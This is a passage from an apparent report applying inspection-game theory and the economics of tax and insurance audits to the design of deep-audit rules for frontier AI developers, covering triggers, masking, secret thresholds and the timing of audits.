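An earlier report, *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994), works this out in full for an inspector who compares recorded and measured stocks of nuclear material and then decides whether to raise an alarm. The report assumes that an investigation after the alarm establishes what happened, so the alarm corresponds to the decision to open a deep audit. The false-alarm probability is then the share of compliant developers that the inspector audits, and the probability of non-detection is the share of violators that the inspector does not audit.

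The two shares can be plotted on a graph, with the chance of auditing a compliant developer on the horizontal axis and the chance of auditing a violator on the vertical axis. A lottery gives both the same chance, so lotteries of every size lie on the diagonal. In the game of Avenhaus and Zamir, an alarm based on no information is likewise a mixed strategy. For the strong 50%/5% trigger, the line rises steeply from the origin as the inspector audits more of the triggered cases, reaching a corner at 5% across and 50% up. A much flatter line then runs to the top right as the inspector adds random audits. The rule that deters with the least auditing is the point where this path reaches a height of 31.25%. The strong trigger's path reaches that height on the steep part, but the weak trigger's corner is only 20% up, so the inspector has to continue along the flat part.

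Audits take up developers' staff time, which slightly lowers the share of triggered cases the inspector needs to audit. If each audit uses staff time worth 1 to the developer, whether or not the developer has committed a violation, that share falls from 62.5% to 60.8%.

More false alarms do not always deter more violations, however. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example with a single inspection during the year in which the operator complies only if the false-alarm probability lies between two values. Below that range the test misses too many violations, and above it false alarms make compliance so unpleasant that the operator again does better by violating. They propose that the inspector choose this probability from the payoffs rather than use a conventional 1% or 5%, but add that nobody had yet applied the procedure in practice, because it requires knowing both sides' payoffs.

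Real inspectors usually have many warning signs. The rule is then to rank every combination of signs by its ratio of firing rates, which is how many times as often it occurs among violators as among compliant developers, and to audit from the top down. This is the Neyman–Pearson test, which misses the fewest violations for any given rate of false alarms. The ranking can be counterintuitive. In one example from Avenhaus and Krieger, violators' measurements are higher on average but also more spread out, so the best test raises an alarm for very low values as well as high ones. Safety results that look unusually clean might justify an audit for the same reason.

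Dionne and colleagues applied this ranking to car insurance claims at a large European insurer. They found 13 yes-or-no signs of fraud, which can occur in 8,192 combinations, and calculated the cutoff that would cost the insurer least. This rule would send 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones to investigators, making a fraudulent claim about 17 times as likely to be investigated. It would save the insurer an estimated €21 million, or 41% of what fraud was costing it. The calculation left out deterrence and assumed that the signs occur independently, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a good set of triggers can achieve.

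With so many combinations, the insurer hardly needs to choose claims at random. It investigates every claim above the cutoff and none below it. The customer still faces a random chance of investigation, because the customer does not control which signs a claim will show. The inspector in the AI example has to choose at random among triggered cases only because it has a single crude sign. If it had a normally distributed score that averaged 1.5 standard deviations higher for violators, it could deter violations by auditing every developer above a fixed cutoff, which would include only 2.3% of compliant developers.

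### Violations the trigger does not see

Suppose developers can also commit a second kind of violation that has the same gain and penalty as the first but does not affect the trigger. For example, a trigger based on customer complaints would probably miss a violation involving a model that a company uses only internally. The trigger goes off 5% of the time for developers who commit this second kind, the same rate as for compliant developers.

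Under the rule that audits 62.5% of triggered cases and nothing else, a developer that commits the unseen violation has only a 3.1% chance of being audited. Its expected payoff is then 10 − 32 × 0.031 = 9, so a developer deterred from the visible violation can switch to the unseen one and keep nine-tenths of the gain. To prevent this, the inspector must audit 31.25% of developers that commit the unseen violation. Since it cannot tell them from compliant developers, it must audit compliant developers just as often, which eliminates the tenfold reduction in audits.

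Following up triggers is still worthwhile in this case. The inspector could audit every developer that sets off the trigger and 27.6% of the others. If every developer complies, the inspector would then audit 31.25% of them, the same share as in the plain lottery, but the chance of an audit for a visible violation rises to 64%. That is enough to deter visible violations worth up to 20 instead of 10, a useful margin if the inspector has underestimated the gain from violating.

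The unseen violation may also be less tempting. If it gains the developer only 4, its threshold is 12.5%, and the inspector can deter both kinds by auditing about 52% of triggered cases and 10.4% of the rest. In general, to deter all violations, the inspector must audit a share of compliant developers at least as high as the threshold for the most tempting violation that the trigger misses. That threshold is higher if deep audits are also worse at finding the unseen kind.

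The inspector's rule therefore has to work against the violation it is worst at detecting. In Avenhaus and Zamir's model, an operator can steal a fixed amount of nuclear material all at once or over several periods, and chooses the plan that the inspector is most likely to miss. Under their assumptions, the inspector's best reply is to add up the discrepancies from all the periods and raise an alarm if the total is too large. The sum depends only on the total stolen, so no way of dividing up the theft is harder to detect than another. Similarly, in a lottery, no kind of violation makes a developer less likely to be chosen for an audit, which makes lotteries valuable against violations that nobody has thought of yet. AI regulators will probably face many such violations and are poorly placed to list them in advance.

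### Random audits as measurement

Even where triggered audits are enough to deter violations, random audits can be worth doing for the information they provide, because triggered cases are not representative of the industry. If 12.5% of developers violate, and the trigger flags 50% of violators and 5% of compliant developers, 59% of the audited developers will be violators. An inspector that audits only triggered cases will also never learn about the half of violators that the trigger misses.

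Dionne and colleagues report that the insurer's staff had referred 857 claims to its investigation unit because they suspected fraud, and that 673 of these (79%) turned out to involve established or suspected fraud. The researchers also drew about 1,000 files at random from claims that had raised no suspicion, and 55 of them contained some indication of fraud, though not proof. If 5.5% of the roughly 500,000 claims that the insurer received each year contained such indications, that would be about 27,000 claims, far more than the 673 in the sample from the investigation unit. The random files also gave the researchers a comparison group of ordinary claims, without which they could not have worked out which signs distinguish fraud from honest claims.

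Random audits that find nothing also provide evidence about how common violations are. If a share *x* of developers violate and an audit finds 80% of violations, the chance that 100 random audits all find nothing is (1 − 0.8*x*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 3.7%, so 100 clean audits put the violation rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. This bound depends on the assumed detection rate, and doubles to about 7.4% if audits find only 40% of violations.

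Because there are so few frontier developers, an inspector doing five random audits per round would need 20 rounds to reach 100 audits, and the companies and their models would have changed many times by then. But 29 clean audits, or about six rounds, are enough to rule out the 12.5% violation rate of the game without commitment or a trigger. Ruling out the 1.4% rate that remains with the strong trigger would take about 265 clean audits. An inspector could collect data faster by drawing individual model releases or test reports instead of whole companies. However, reports from the same company are likely to be good or bad together, so 100 reports from five companies are less informative than 100 from different ones.

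Getting this information through random audits means auditing more compliant developers. Random audits also add to deterrence, which partly offsets the increase by letting the inspector audit less often after a trigger. If the inspector with the strong trigger sets a baseline random rate of 5%, it can lower the audit rate after a trigger from 62.5% to 57.5%. It then audits 7.6% of compliant developers instead of 3.1%. With 16 developers, that is about 1.2 audits per round instead of 0.5.

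The firing rate for violators is harder to measure, because the inspector first has to find violators without the trigger's help. Suppose 12.5% of developers violate and the inspector carries out 200 random audits. The inspector would find about 20 violators, and the trigger would have gone off for about ten of them. A 95% confidence interval for the firing rate would run from 27% to 73%, so the inspector could not be sure that the rate exceeds 31.25%, the level above which triggered audits alone can deter violations. If all developers comply, random audits find no violators, and the inspector learns nothing about how many the trigger would miss.

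## Theory: what changes when developers know the escalation rules

The 50%/5% trigger lets an inspector deter violations while auditing only 3.1% of compliant developers, provided that developers can't suppress the warning sign without complying. Real developers will often have other ways to suppress it. They will also know part of the escalation rule, which sets the probability that each signal or past record leads to a deep audit. A public regulator usually has to publish some of this rule, and companies can infer more from experience. Whether this knowledge strengthens or weakens deterrence depends on which part they know.

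### Four things a developer may know

Knowing the audit probabilities strengthens deterrence if the probabilities are high enough. Developers that don't know them have to guess. Suppose a violator's true chance of a deep audit is 35%, but half of developers believe it is 20% and the other half believe it is 50%. If the inspector keeps the figure secret, only the developers that believe it is 50% comply. If the inspector announces it and developers believe the announcement, all of them comply. Now suppose the true chance is 25%, and half of developers guess 10% while the other half guess 40%. Secrecy deters half of them, and an announcement deters none. An inspector with too few audits therefore has a reason to keep the rate secret, although developers may take its silence to mean that the rate is low.

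Knowing *what the trigger measures* usually weakens deterrence, because a developer can then suppress that sign or switch to a violation that does not affect it. This knowledge does no harm if suppressing the sign is impossible or very expensive. Publishing the trigger may even help if the sign is something like customer complaints, since more customers will then know where to complain. Developers do need to know that violations tend to lead to audits, but the inspector can announce the overall chance that a violation leads to an audit without listing the signs.

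Knowing the exact threshold matters when developers can choose the size of a violation. Suppose a routine check gives each developer a score for unexplained gaps in its records, and honest mistakes give compliant developers between 0 and 4 points, spread evenly. A violation of size s, where s can be up to 10, gains the developer s and adds s points to its score, while the penalty and detection rate stay as before. If the inspector audits every score above 4 and no others, a developer with 1 point from honest mistakes can add a violation of size 3 at no risk. Field researchers look for signs of this behavior in the form of bunching just below known thresholds.

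The inspector could instead draw the threshold at random between 0 and 32 after the scores are in. A score of *s* then leads to an audit with probability *s*/32, so a violator's expected loss is 32 × *s*/32 = *s*. Since the score is at least as large as the violation, no violation has a positive expected payoff. The inspector has to audit 6.25% of compliant developers, compared with none under the fixed threshold, but it can publish the whole rule except the number it will draw.

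Developers that learn the *realized schedule* before acting are no longer deterred if they are not on it. Even if only one developer in five finds out in time whether a 31.25% lottery selected it, 68.75% of those developers learn that they are safe and violate. The overall violation rate is then 13.75%, which is higher than the 12.5% in the game without commitment. Raising the audit probability to 50% only lowers the rate to 10%. The main exception to the harm from disclosure is Lazear's case, where the inspector has too few audits to deter everyone and does better by naming the developers it will watch. Researchers have also simulated the disclosure of schedules in AI audits.

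### Masking

Masking, or suppressing the warning sign, affects deterrence through only two numbers: what it costs and how far it lowers the firing rate. Suppose that, for a cost of 2, a violator can lower its firing rate from 50% to 5%, the same as a compliant developer's. Under the rule that audits 62.5% of triggered cases and no others, its chance of an audit falls to 0.05 × 62.5% = 3.1%, and its expected payoff is

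10 − 2 − 32 × 0.031 = 7.

The rule that deterred every developer now deters none.

To deter a masked violator, the inspector must audit it with probability (10 − 2) / 32 = 25%. The trigger goes off equally often for compliant developers and masked violators, so the inspector has to audit 25% of compliant developers too. With 16 developers, that means four deep audits per round. A lottery needs five, and the trigger needs one every two rounds when violators don't mask. When they do, the trigger requires fewer audits than a lottery only because it imposes the masking cost on violators.

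The inspector also has to keep acting on the trigger. If it ignored the trigger and audited 25% of cases at random, violators would stop masking and earn 10 − 8 = 2. To prevent this, it has to audit at least 38% of triggered cases and about 24% of the others.

An inspector that cannot commit does much worse. If all violators mask, the trigger carries no information, and an audit is worthwhile only if at least 12.5% of developers violate, as in the game with no trigger. Masking therefore raises the violation rate from 1.4% back to 12.5%.

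Masking may be less effective than this, so the next table keeps its cost at 2 and varies the firing rate a violator can reach. Each row gives the lowest-cost rule that deters violations when the inspector can commit.

| Violator's firing rate after masking | Audit probability after a trigger | Baseline random rate | Compliant developers audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (masking has no effect) | 62.5% | 0% | 3.1% |
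| 30% | 83.3% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 100% | 6.25% | 10.9% |
| 5% | 38% or more | 24% or less | 25% |

Masking that lowers the trigger's firing rate to 30% hardly matters, because the inspector can compensate by auditing a larger share of triggered cases. The effect of masking grows sharply once the trigger fires so rarely that auditing every triggered case is not enough.

If masking can lower the firing rate to 5%, the original rule deters violations only when masking costs at least 9, or nine-tenths of the gain from violating. An inspector may therefore prefer a noisier trigger that costs more to mask. A trigger that fires for 40% of violators and 10% of compliant developers is much less accurate than the 50%/5% trigger, but if masking it costs 7.5, the inspector can deter violations by auditing 78% of triggered cases, which means auditing only 7.8% of compliant developers.

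Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, derive a similar condition for people who fake information to pass a screening, such as loan applicants. In their model, the total cost of faking is the cost of producing the fake plus the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. In one example, an applicant can fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2 or honestly earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, and loses 2 if caught faking. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

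The burden of complying matters as much as the burden of faking. If a regulator reduced the burden of complying by 2, for example by providing testing tools, the gain from violating would fall from 10 to 8. A 25% lottery would then deter violations without a trigger, at the same audit rate as the masked trigger.

### Drawing the trigger in secret

Now suppose the inspector has two triggers, each with the 50%/5% firing rates, and draws one for each round. Developers know both triggers but not which one is in use. Masking each trigger costs 2, so a violator that wants to be sure of hiding must spend 4. The audit rate for compliant developers can then fall to (10 − 4) / 32 = 18.75%, or three audits per round with 16 developers. Masking only one trigger is no better for the violator, as long as the inspector audits at least 45% of triggered cases.

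If the draw leaks, a violator needs to mask only one trigger, and a violation yields 8 − 32 × 0.1875 = 2. An inspector with the resources to run both triggers openly in every round avoids this risk and needs the same 18.75%, because violators still have to mask both. With two triggers, the secret draw's only advantage is that the inspector runs one routine check per round instead of two.

The saving depends on the costs of masking each sign adding up. If the same effort suppresses most of both signs, so that masking both costs 2.5, the needed rate is 23.4%. This might happen with two triggers based on the same internal records, but probably not with a records check and a whistleblower line.

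With five triggers, and masking each one lowering a violator's payoff by 2, the inspector can return to auditing 62.5% of triggered cases and no others. Masking one trigger lowers the average rate at which the violator's triggers fire by only nine percentage points. This reduces its expected loss from audits by 1.8, which is less than the 2 it loses by masking, so the violator does better not to mask.

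### Triggers based on the developer's own reports

Many of the signs available to an AI regulator come from developers' own reports, including test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. Developers can easily falsify these, but economists have found report-based audit rules that do better than random selection even when everyone knows the rules. These rules work because a developer would lie only to lighten its obligations, so the inspector does not need to audit reports that would make them heavier.

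This idea goes back to *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979). In one version of the model, an investor finances a firm, and only the firm knows what the project earned unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the firm's payment to the investor cannot depend on those earnings, so it has to be a fixed sum. A firm that claims to have earned too little to pay this sum is audited. The best contract of this kind resembles ordinary debt, with audits only when the firm defaults.

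*Income Tax Compliance in a Principal-Agent Framework* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1985) applied the same approach to tax, comparing random audits with a cutoff rule that audits everyone who reports income below a certain level and no one above it. The cutoff rule always did at least as well. If taxes and fines are lump sums, it is the cheapest way to get truthful reports. When the tax rises with income, however, people with high incomes can report income just at the cutoff. *The Tax Compliance*, a March 1986 magazine article from Caltech, points out that such a rule audits only people who have no incentive to lie, while the threat of an audit limits how far everyone else can underreport.

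Townsend had already found that auditing every bad report can be wasteful. In his example with two possible outcomes, a firm that did well but claims to have done badly loses everything if it is audited. That penalty is large enough to keep the firm honest even if the parties audit bad reports with a probability somewhat below 1, which saves part of the audit cost. He acknowledged that this weakened his results about debt.

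Random audits and developers' reports can work together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. A high-concern result requires safeguards that cost 10, a moderate-concern result requires safeguards that cost 4, and a low-concern result requires none. A developer with a high-concern result saves 6 by reporting moderate concern and 10 by reporting low concern, so the audit probabilities that deter these lies are 6/32 and 10/32, respectively.

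| Reported result | Cost of safeguards | Developers, if all are honest | Audit probability | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High concern | 10 | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Moderate concern | 4 | 30 | 18.75% | 5.6 |
| Low concern | 0 | 50 | 31.25% | 15.6 |

The rule takes about 21 audits, compared with 31 for a uniform lottery. Publishing it does not help developers who lie, because the expected penalty for each false report is at least as large as the saving. A cutoff rule that audits every report of low concern and no others would take 50 audits, and the 20 high-concern developers would all report moderate concern. Auditing every report of moderate concern as well would prevent this, but would take 80 audits.

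Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, show that this pattern holds much more generally. In their model, a tax collector chooses the taxes, the audit probabilities and the payments after an audit, but can never take more than taxpayers have or pay them money on balance. In an efficient scheme, the audit probability falls as reported wealth rises, the highest report never leads to an audit, and audits are usually random. Reinganum and Wilde found that fixed cutoffs were best because they considered only lump-sum taxes. Border and Sobel assume that taxpayers care only about their average payoff, but they also mention a model by Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png, published in 1989, in which taxpayers dislike risk and random audits of some reports are still optimal under broad conditions.

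In both models, people whose audits show they told the truth also receive a reward. An AI developer, for example, could pay a fee of 1 on each report of low concern and receive about 3.5 if an audit finds nothing wrong. Honest developers would break even on average, but liars would usually lose the fee, so the audit probability for these reports could fall from 31.25% to 28.75%. In the Caltech article, Border says he does not expect such rebates to become part of tax law, partly because honest people who were not audited would get nothing.

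All of these schemes require the inspector to commit to its audit rule, because if the rule works, the inspector already knows that an audit will confirm the report, and with a rebate it also has to pay for the confirmation. *The Tax Compliance Game*, by Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, therefore studies a tax agency that decides whom to audit only after it sees the returns. Some taxpayers always comply, while strategic taxpayers lie when they gain from it. Caltech reports that in the simplest version, the proportion of strategic taxpayers surprisingly affects neither the number of audits nor the number of lies. The same is true of the inspection game without commitment. If half of all developers would never violate, the overall violation rate of 12.5% means that a quarter of the others do. A larger share of honest developers would therefore not reduce violations, unless strategic developers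 became so rare that audits were no longer worth their cost.

### Which reports to treat as suspicious

An inspector often knows some facts about a developer independently of its report, and these can rule out certain lies. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study agencies that score people partly on what they say about themselves and grant a benefit to everyone above a threshold. Some reports must be true because no one with the same known facts could gain from lying, others must be false because the known facts contradict them, and the rest are suspicious.

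The best policy is the one that minimizes the largest gain anyone could get from lying. It never audits reports that must be true, always audits those that must be false, and audits all suspicious ones with the same probability. The probabilities are equal because every lie that gets someone over the threshold is worth the same, so liars would choose whichever of these lies was least likely to lead to an audit.

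Suppose 16 developers all report that their models fall below a danger threshold, and independent records of computing power show that six of the models are too small to exceed it. Five random audits across all 16 developers would give each a 31.25% chance of being audited, which deters lies worth up to 10. If the inspector limits the five audits to the remaining ten developers, the chance rises to 50%, which deters lies worth up to 16. Alternatively, the inspector could keep the chance for those ten at 31.25% and do about three audits. Equal audit chances would be wrong in the example with three levels of concern, however, because a lie there can save a developer either 6 or 10.

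Estornell and colleagues prove that finding the reports that must be true is computationally hard in general, because the known and reported facts may be related in complicated ways. With 16 companies, getting independent facts is probably the harder problem. An inspector with none would have to treat every favourable report as suspicious.

Reducing the reward for a favourable report is another way to save audits. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how to divide a good among several people when only a few of them can be audited. The best scheme uses a cutoff on reports to target random audits, and also adjusts how much each person receives. In the AI example, the regulator could require safeguards costing 2 even from developers that report low concern. This would reduce the most that a lie could save from 10 to 8, and the number of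 audits from about 21 to 18. But the 50 honest low-concern developers would pay 100 in total to save three audits that cost 2 each, which is worthwhile only if the inspector cannot carry out more audits.

### Adjusting audit rates to the reports received

An inspector could also wait until all the reports are in before setting its audit rates. If unusually many developers reported low concern, for instance, it could audit more of them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compares this adaptive approach with announcing a fixed audit probability for each report in advance. It judges each policy by its worst equilibrium for the inspector, since an announced policy may be consistent with both honest and dishonest behaviour.

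Das and colleagues find that adapting audits to the distribution of reports has no advantage over a fixed policy if four conditions hold. Each person must be too small a part of the population to change the distribution, audits must be perfectly accurate, the penalty for a false report must be at least as large as the benefit from it, and the penalty must not rise proportionally faster than the benefit. A flat fine meets the last condition. What a person does then depends only on the audit probabilities they face, and a fixed policy can set the same probabilities.

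A fixed audit rate does need to be slightly above the threshold. In one of their examples, the inspector's payoff is almost 15/8 if it audits slightly more than 25% of favourable reports. At exactly 25%, people are indifferent between honesty and lying, and the inspector's payoff in the worst equilibrium drops to 1/4.

The result may not carry over to frontier AI, because with 16 developers each report noticeably changes the distribution. Das and colleagues list small groups and imperfect audits among the problems they leave open. Small numbers also make the distribution a poor warning sign. If each of 16 models has a 30% chance of failing a test, about five will fail on average. But even if every developer is honest, there is about a 25% chance that three or fewer will report a failure, so an inspector that ordered extra audits whenever the total was low would often be reacting to chance.

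A fixed *probability* of audit is also different from a fixed *number* of audits. The rule with three levels of concern takes about 21 audits if everyone is honest. Suppose the inspector can do only 21, and all 20 high-concern developers report low concern. There are now 70 low-concern reports, and the audits left over after moderate-concern reports are checked give each a 22% chance of being audited. A developer then gains 10 − 32 × 0.22 = 3.0 by lying, so none has a reason to return to honesty. To prevent this, the inspector must be able to audit the promised 31.25% of low-concern reports even if all 100 developers file one, which would take 31 audits. If developers believe it can, they will report honestly and it will need only about 21. A legislature could fund the extra audits with a reserve that the agency may spend only when favourable reports exceed the expected number.

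### Secret thresholds and repeated audits

The argument for keeping a threshold secret is that developers cannot deliberately stay just below it. In the 1980s, the US Internal Revenue Service used a secret formula to choose which tax returns to audit. According to Caltech, it ran 50,000 random audits every two or three years and used the results to build the formula, which scored all other returns. The agency then selected returns with high scores for audit because they were the most likely to need large corrections. Since taxpayers did not know the formula, they could not adjust their returns to get a low score.

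However, secrecy makes commitment harder, because outsiders cannot check whether an inspector is following a rule they cannot see. Graetz and colleagues dropped the assumption of commitment partly because the scoring formula was secret. The masking example gives a rough comparison if each violation does 50 in harm. With a secret trigger that no one can mask and no commitment, 1.4% of developers violate, and the expected harm is 0.70 per developer. With a published trigger that violators can mask and a binding promise to audit 25% of compliant developers, no one violates, and the audits cost 0.50 per developer. Secrecy is slightly worse here even if the trigger stays secret. If the secret gets out and the inspector still has no commitment, expected harm rises to 6.25 per developer. Secrecy is better only if the trigger stays secret and each violation does less than about 35 in harm.

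An inspector could in principle have both by leaving a sealed copy of its rule with a court or a national audit office, which would check afterwards that the inspector had followed it.

The usual objection to keeping the rule secret is that developers can infer it from repeated audits, since each decision to audit or not gives them some information. Suppose the inspector audits all scores above a fixed secret threshold, and each round the scores of 16 developers are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. If the developers share their scores and whether they were audited, they can narrow the threshold to a range of about 1.2 points on average after one round and about 0.3 points after four. Competitors may not share this information directly, but it can still spread through the law firms they have in common and the former staff they hire from each other.

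If the inspector secretly picks one of two signs as the trigger for audits and never changes it, the secret can leak in the same way. Even compliant developers sometimes show one of the signs, and they can see which one tends to lead to an audit. If the inspector audits every triggered case, 16 developers that pool their experience will probably identify the trigger within one or two rounds. If it audits only 45% of triggered cases and makes up the difference with random audits, they will need about ten rounds to be fairly sure. Both rules audit 18.75% of compliant developers, so as long as the developers comply, the second rule protects the secret for longer without requiring more audits.

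A better solution is to draw a new trigger every round. Developers can then learn from past audits which triggers the inspector might use and how often, but not which one is in use now. The inspector can publish the list of triggers and their probabilities, which developers would eventually work out anyway, and needs to keep only the current draw secret.

A new draw does not help if developers can pay for masking once and benefit from it for years. If masking both triggers costs 4 and lasts eight rounds, the cost is only 0.5 per round, and the audit rate needed for compliant developers rises from 18.75% to 29.7%, almost as high as with a plain lottery. The inspector would then have to keep adding new triggers at least as fast as developers learned to mask the old ones.

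## Theory: audits spread over time and escalation based on past record

The single-round games leave out developers that plan across rounds, such as one that masks a warning sign once and benefits for eight rounds. An inspector that audits over several rounds also faces new problems. Its budget can run out before the year ends, developers can count its visits, and it has to decide whether one round's findings should change the next round's audits.

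### One audit for two periods

Dresher's 1962 game deals with the budget problem. In the smallest version, the inspector has one inspection for two periods. The developer may violate once, and it sees each inspection as it happens. The inspector can catch a violation only by inspecting in the period it occurs. The inspector gets +1 for a violation it catches, −1 for one it misses and 0 if the developer never violates, and the developer gets the opposite.

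The way to solve the game is to start from the end. If the inspection is still unused in the second period, the inspector will use it, so the developer complies and the payoff is 0. If the inspection is gone, the developer violates safely and the inspector gets −1. Putting these results into the first period gives the following payoffs to the inspector:

| | Developer complies in period 1 | Developer violates in period 1 |
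|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects in period 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects in the first period with probability *p*, its expected payoff is −*p* when the developer complies in that period and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when the developer violates. These payoffs are equal at *p* = 1/3, where both are −1/3. By the same calculation, the developer violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

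The same step solves longer games. With three periods and one inspection, the 0 in the lower left cell becomes −1/3, because waiting leads to the two-period game just solved. The inspector then inspects in the first period with probability 1/4 and expects a payoff of −1/2. Repeating the step gives the results for a year of four quarters.

| Inspections for four quarters | Chance of inspecting in the first quarter | Inspector's expected payoff |
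|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −1 |
| 1 | 20% | −0.60 |
| 2 | 36% | −0.27 |
| 3 | 47% | −0.07 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |

An inspector with one inspection uses it with probability 20% in each of the first three quarters and 40% in the last. The probability is higher in the last quarter because a developer that waits until then will know whether the inspection has already happened.

If the inspector commits to this schedule, the developer complies until the inspections run out, as in von Stengel's game, and then violates in every remaining period in which it has something to gain. In the two-period game, the developer violates with probability 1/3, so the inspector's expected payoff is still −1/3. Commitment avoids some missed violations but also gives up the +1 for catching others. Commitment helps the inspector when even a caught violation is bad for it, because the violation shows that the inspection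 system failed to deter. If a catch is worth −0.5 to the inspector instead of +1, its expected payoff is −2/3 without commitment and −1/3 with it.

The inspector can choose the best schedule without knowing whether it has already missed a violation, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the developer's gain from it. Von Stengel let the developer violate several times, with a different gain each time, and found that under this condition the best schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left. A flat fine would not meet the condition if some violations were worth much more than others, and the best schedule would then depend on violations the inspector cannot see.

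The schedule depends on what happens after a violation is caught. Von Stengel's game ends at that point. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, study a game that continues, using the example of a firm that can dump one truckload of toxic waste in a river each day or pay to dispose of it legally. Suppose there are 20 days and 20 truckloads, legal disposal costs half as much as being caught, and the inspector can watch on only one day. The inspector should watch on the first day with probability 1/2. If a catch ended the game, with the same stakes, the probability would be only 1/21, because a firm that dumped on the first day would risk losing the chance to dump on the other 19. An AI developer that is fined can violate again in the next round, but one that loses access to a market may not be able to, so an inspector that can only impose fines needs a higher audit rate.

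### Why audited developers should stay in the draw

A regulator might, for fairness, audit every developer once before auditing any of them again. Suppose there are 15 developers, the inspector does five deep audits per round, and a violation can be detected only in the round when it occurs. The payoffs are the same as in the single-round example, with a deterrence threshold of 31.25%.

In the first round of a three-round cycle, each developer has a 33.3% chance of an audit, and all of them comply. In the second, the five already audited know they won't be audited again that cycle, so they violate, while the other ten face a 50% chance and comply. In the third, the ten already audited violate. Over the cycle, the regulator does 15 audits and developers commit 15 violations. If the regulator instead drew five names at random from all 15 in every round, it would do the same number of audits,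 but each developer would face a 33.3% chance every time and none would violate. Some developers would be audited twice in a row, which may seem unfair to them, but the possibility of a second audit deters them from violating after the first.

The rotation does better if an audit can uncover what happened in earlier rounds. A developer that violates just after its audit must then keep the violation hidden through the next audit, which is at most five rounds away. The choice between random and predictable dates therefore depends a good deal on how long a violation remains detectable.

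### Random or predictable dates

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes at random times. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely. Only an inspection reveals the current quality to the public. The firm pays no fines but benefits from a good reputation, and the regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance.

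If the regulator cares mainly about incentives, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance of inspection no matter how long ago the last one was. Suppose an inspection today would reward today's work in full, but one *t* years from now would reward it only e^(−*t*) times as much, because the effect of the work fades and the firm cares less about the distant future. Suppose also that the firm works only if it expects at least half of the full reward. With fixed dates, incentives are weakest just after an inspection, so the next one can be at most 0.69 years away, which requires 1.44 inspections per year. Random inspections at an average rate of one per year give the firm an expected reward of exactly half at every moment. Fixed dates require 44% more inspections because they give the firm almost twice the incentive it needs shortly before each one.

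Evenly spaced inspections tell a regulator more than random ones. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn little from looking again. When random inspections average one per year, about 22% come within three months of the previous one. A regulator that mainly wants to know which firms are safe should therefore inspect at fixed intervals. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which have certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, while restaurant hygiene programmes typically rely on surprise visits.

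When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. After an inspection, the firm gets a fixed-length "holiday" from further inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the others at random, at a constant rate. The holiday disappears if the regulator places no value on information. Varas and colleagues expect that adding fines would favour fixed dates, because the firm would then need less incentive from the timing of inspections.

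For AI developers, the holiday would probably have to be short, because a company that replaces its main model every few months can have very different safeguards a year after an audit. The holiday also does not deter violations that a company can commit and conceal before it ends. It is better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as whether a company has a working incident-reporting system, than to checking whether a company skipped one test before one release.

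*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) describes a related result for an inspector that can commit. Random inspections are best when the inspected party's job is to avoid a breakdown, and inspections on fixed dates are best when its job is to achieve a breakthrough.

The reason is that a breakdown or breakthrough may end the project before the inspector arrives. Compare an inspection in exactly 12 months with one that is equally likely to come after 3 or 21 months. Suppose a developer that neglects safety has a 50% chance each year of an accident that ends its project. It has a 50% chance of reaching the fixed inspection but a 57% chance of reaching the random one, so the random date is more of a threat. Suppose instead that a developer that works hard has a 50% chance each year of finishing its project, while one that does not work never finishes. An idle developer will be inspected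 under either plan. But a hard-working developer has a 50% chance of being inspected with the fixed date and a 57% chance with the random one, so the fixed date deters idleness equally well with fewer expected visits.

Most of what regulators ask of AI developers is closer to avoiding a breakdown, which favours random audit dates. The argument is weaker if an accident would harm the public without ending the developer's project, because neglecting safety then does little to shorten the time in which an inspector could catch the developer.

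### When the inspector cannot commit to random dates

Achim and Knoepfle study an inspector that cannot bind itself in advance. The developer reports whether it is in compliance, and the inspector uses inspections and fines to keep it honest. Their motivating case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. To save money, the US aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own planes, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work.

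In the best equilibrium for the inspector, a developer that reports compliance pays nothing and is inspected at regular, predictable intervals. A developer that reports a problem pays a lump sum, then a steady fine until it is back in compliance, and is not inspected during that time. The lump sum is smaller if the developer reports early. Without this discount, a developer might stay silent and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection.

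Developers report truthfully in this equilibrium, so the inspector is tempted to stop inspecting. It continues because developers would stop complying if they concluded that it was no longer vigilant. This threat is strongest when inspection dates are predictable. If the inspector is due every January and does not appear, the developer knows at once. If inspections are random and average one per year, even an honest inspector has a 13.5% chance of not visiting a developer for two years and a 5% chance of not visiting for three, so an inspector could skip many visits before developers were sure that it was cheating.

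Periodic inspection is therefore best in this model because the inspector cannot commit, not because of self-reporting. If the inspector could commit, random inspections would be cheaper, even with the same reports. Achim and Knoepfle suggest ways to get that commitment, such as having one body plan the inspections and another carry them out, or sampling cases for inspection and keeping records that the public can check. A public draw like the one described earlier would serve the same purpose.

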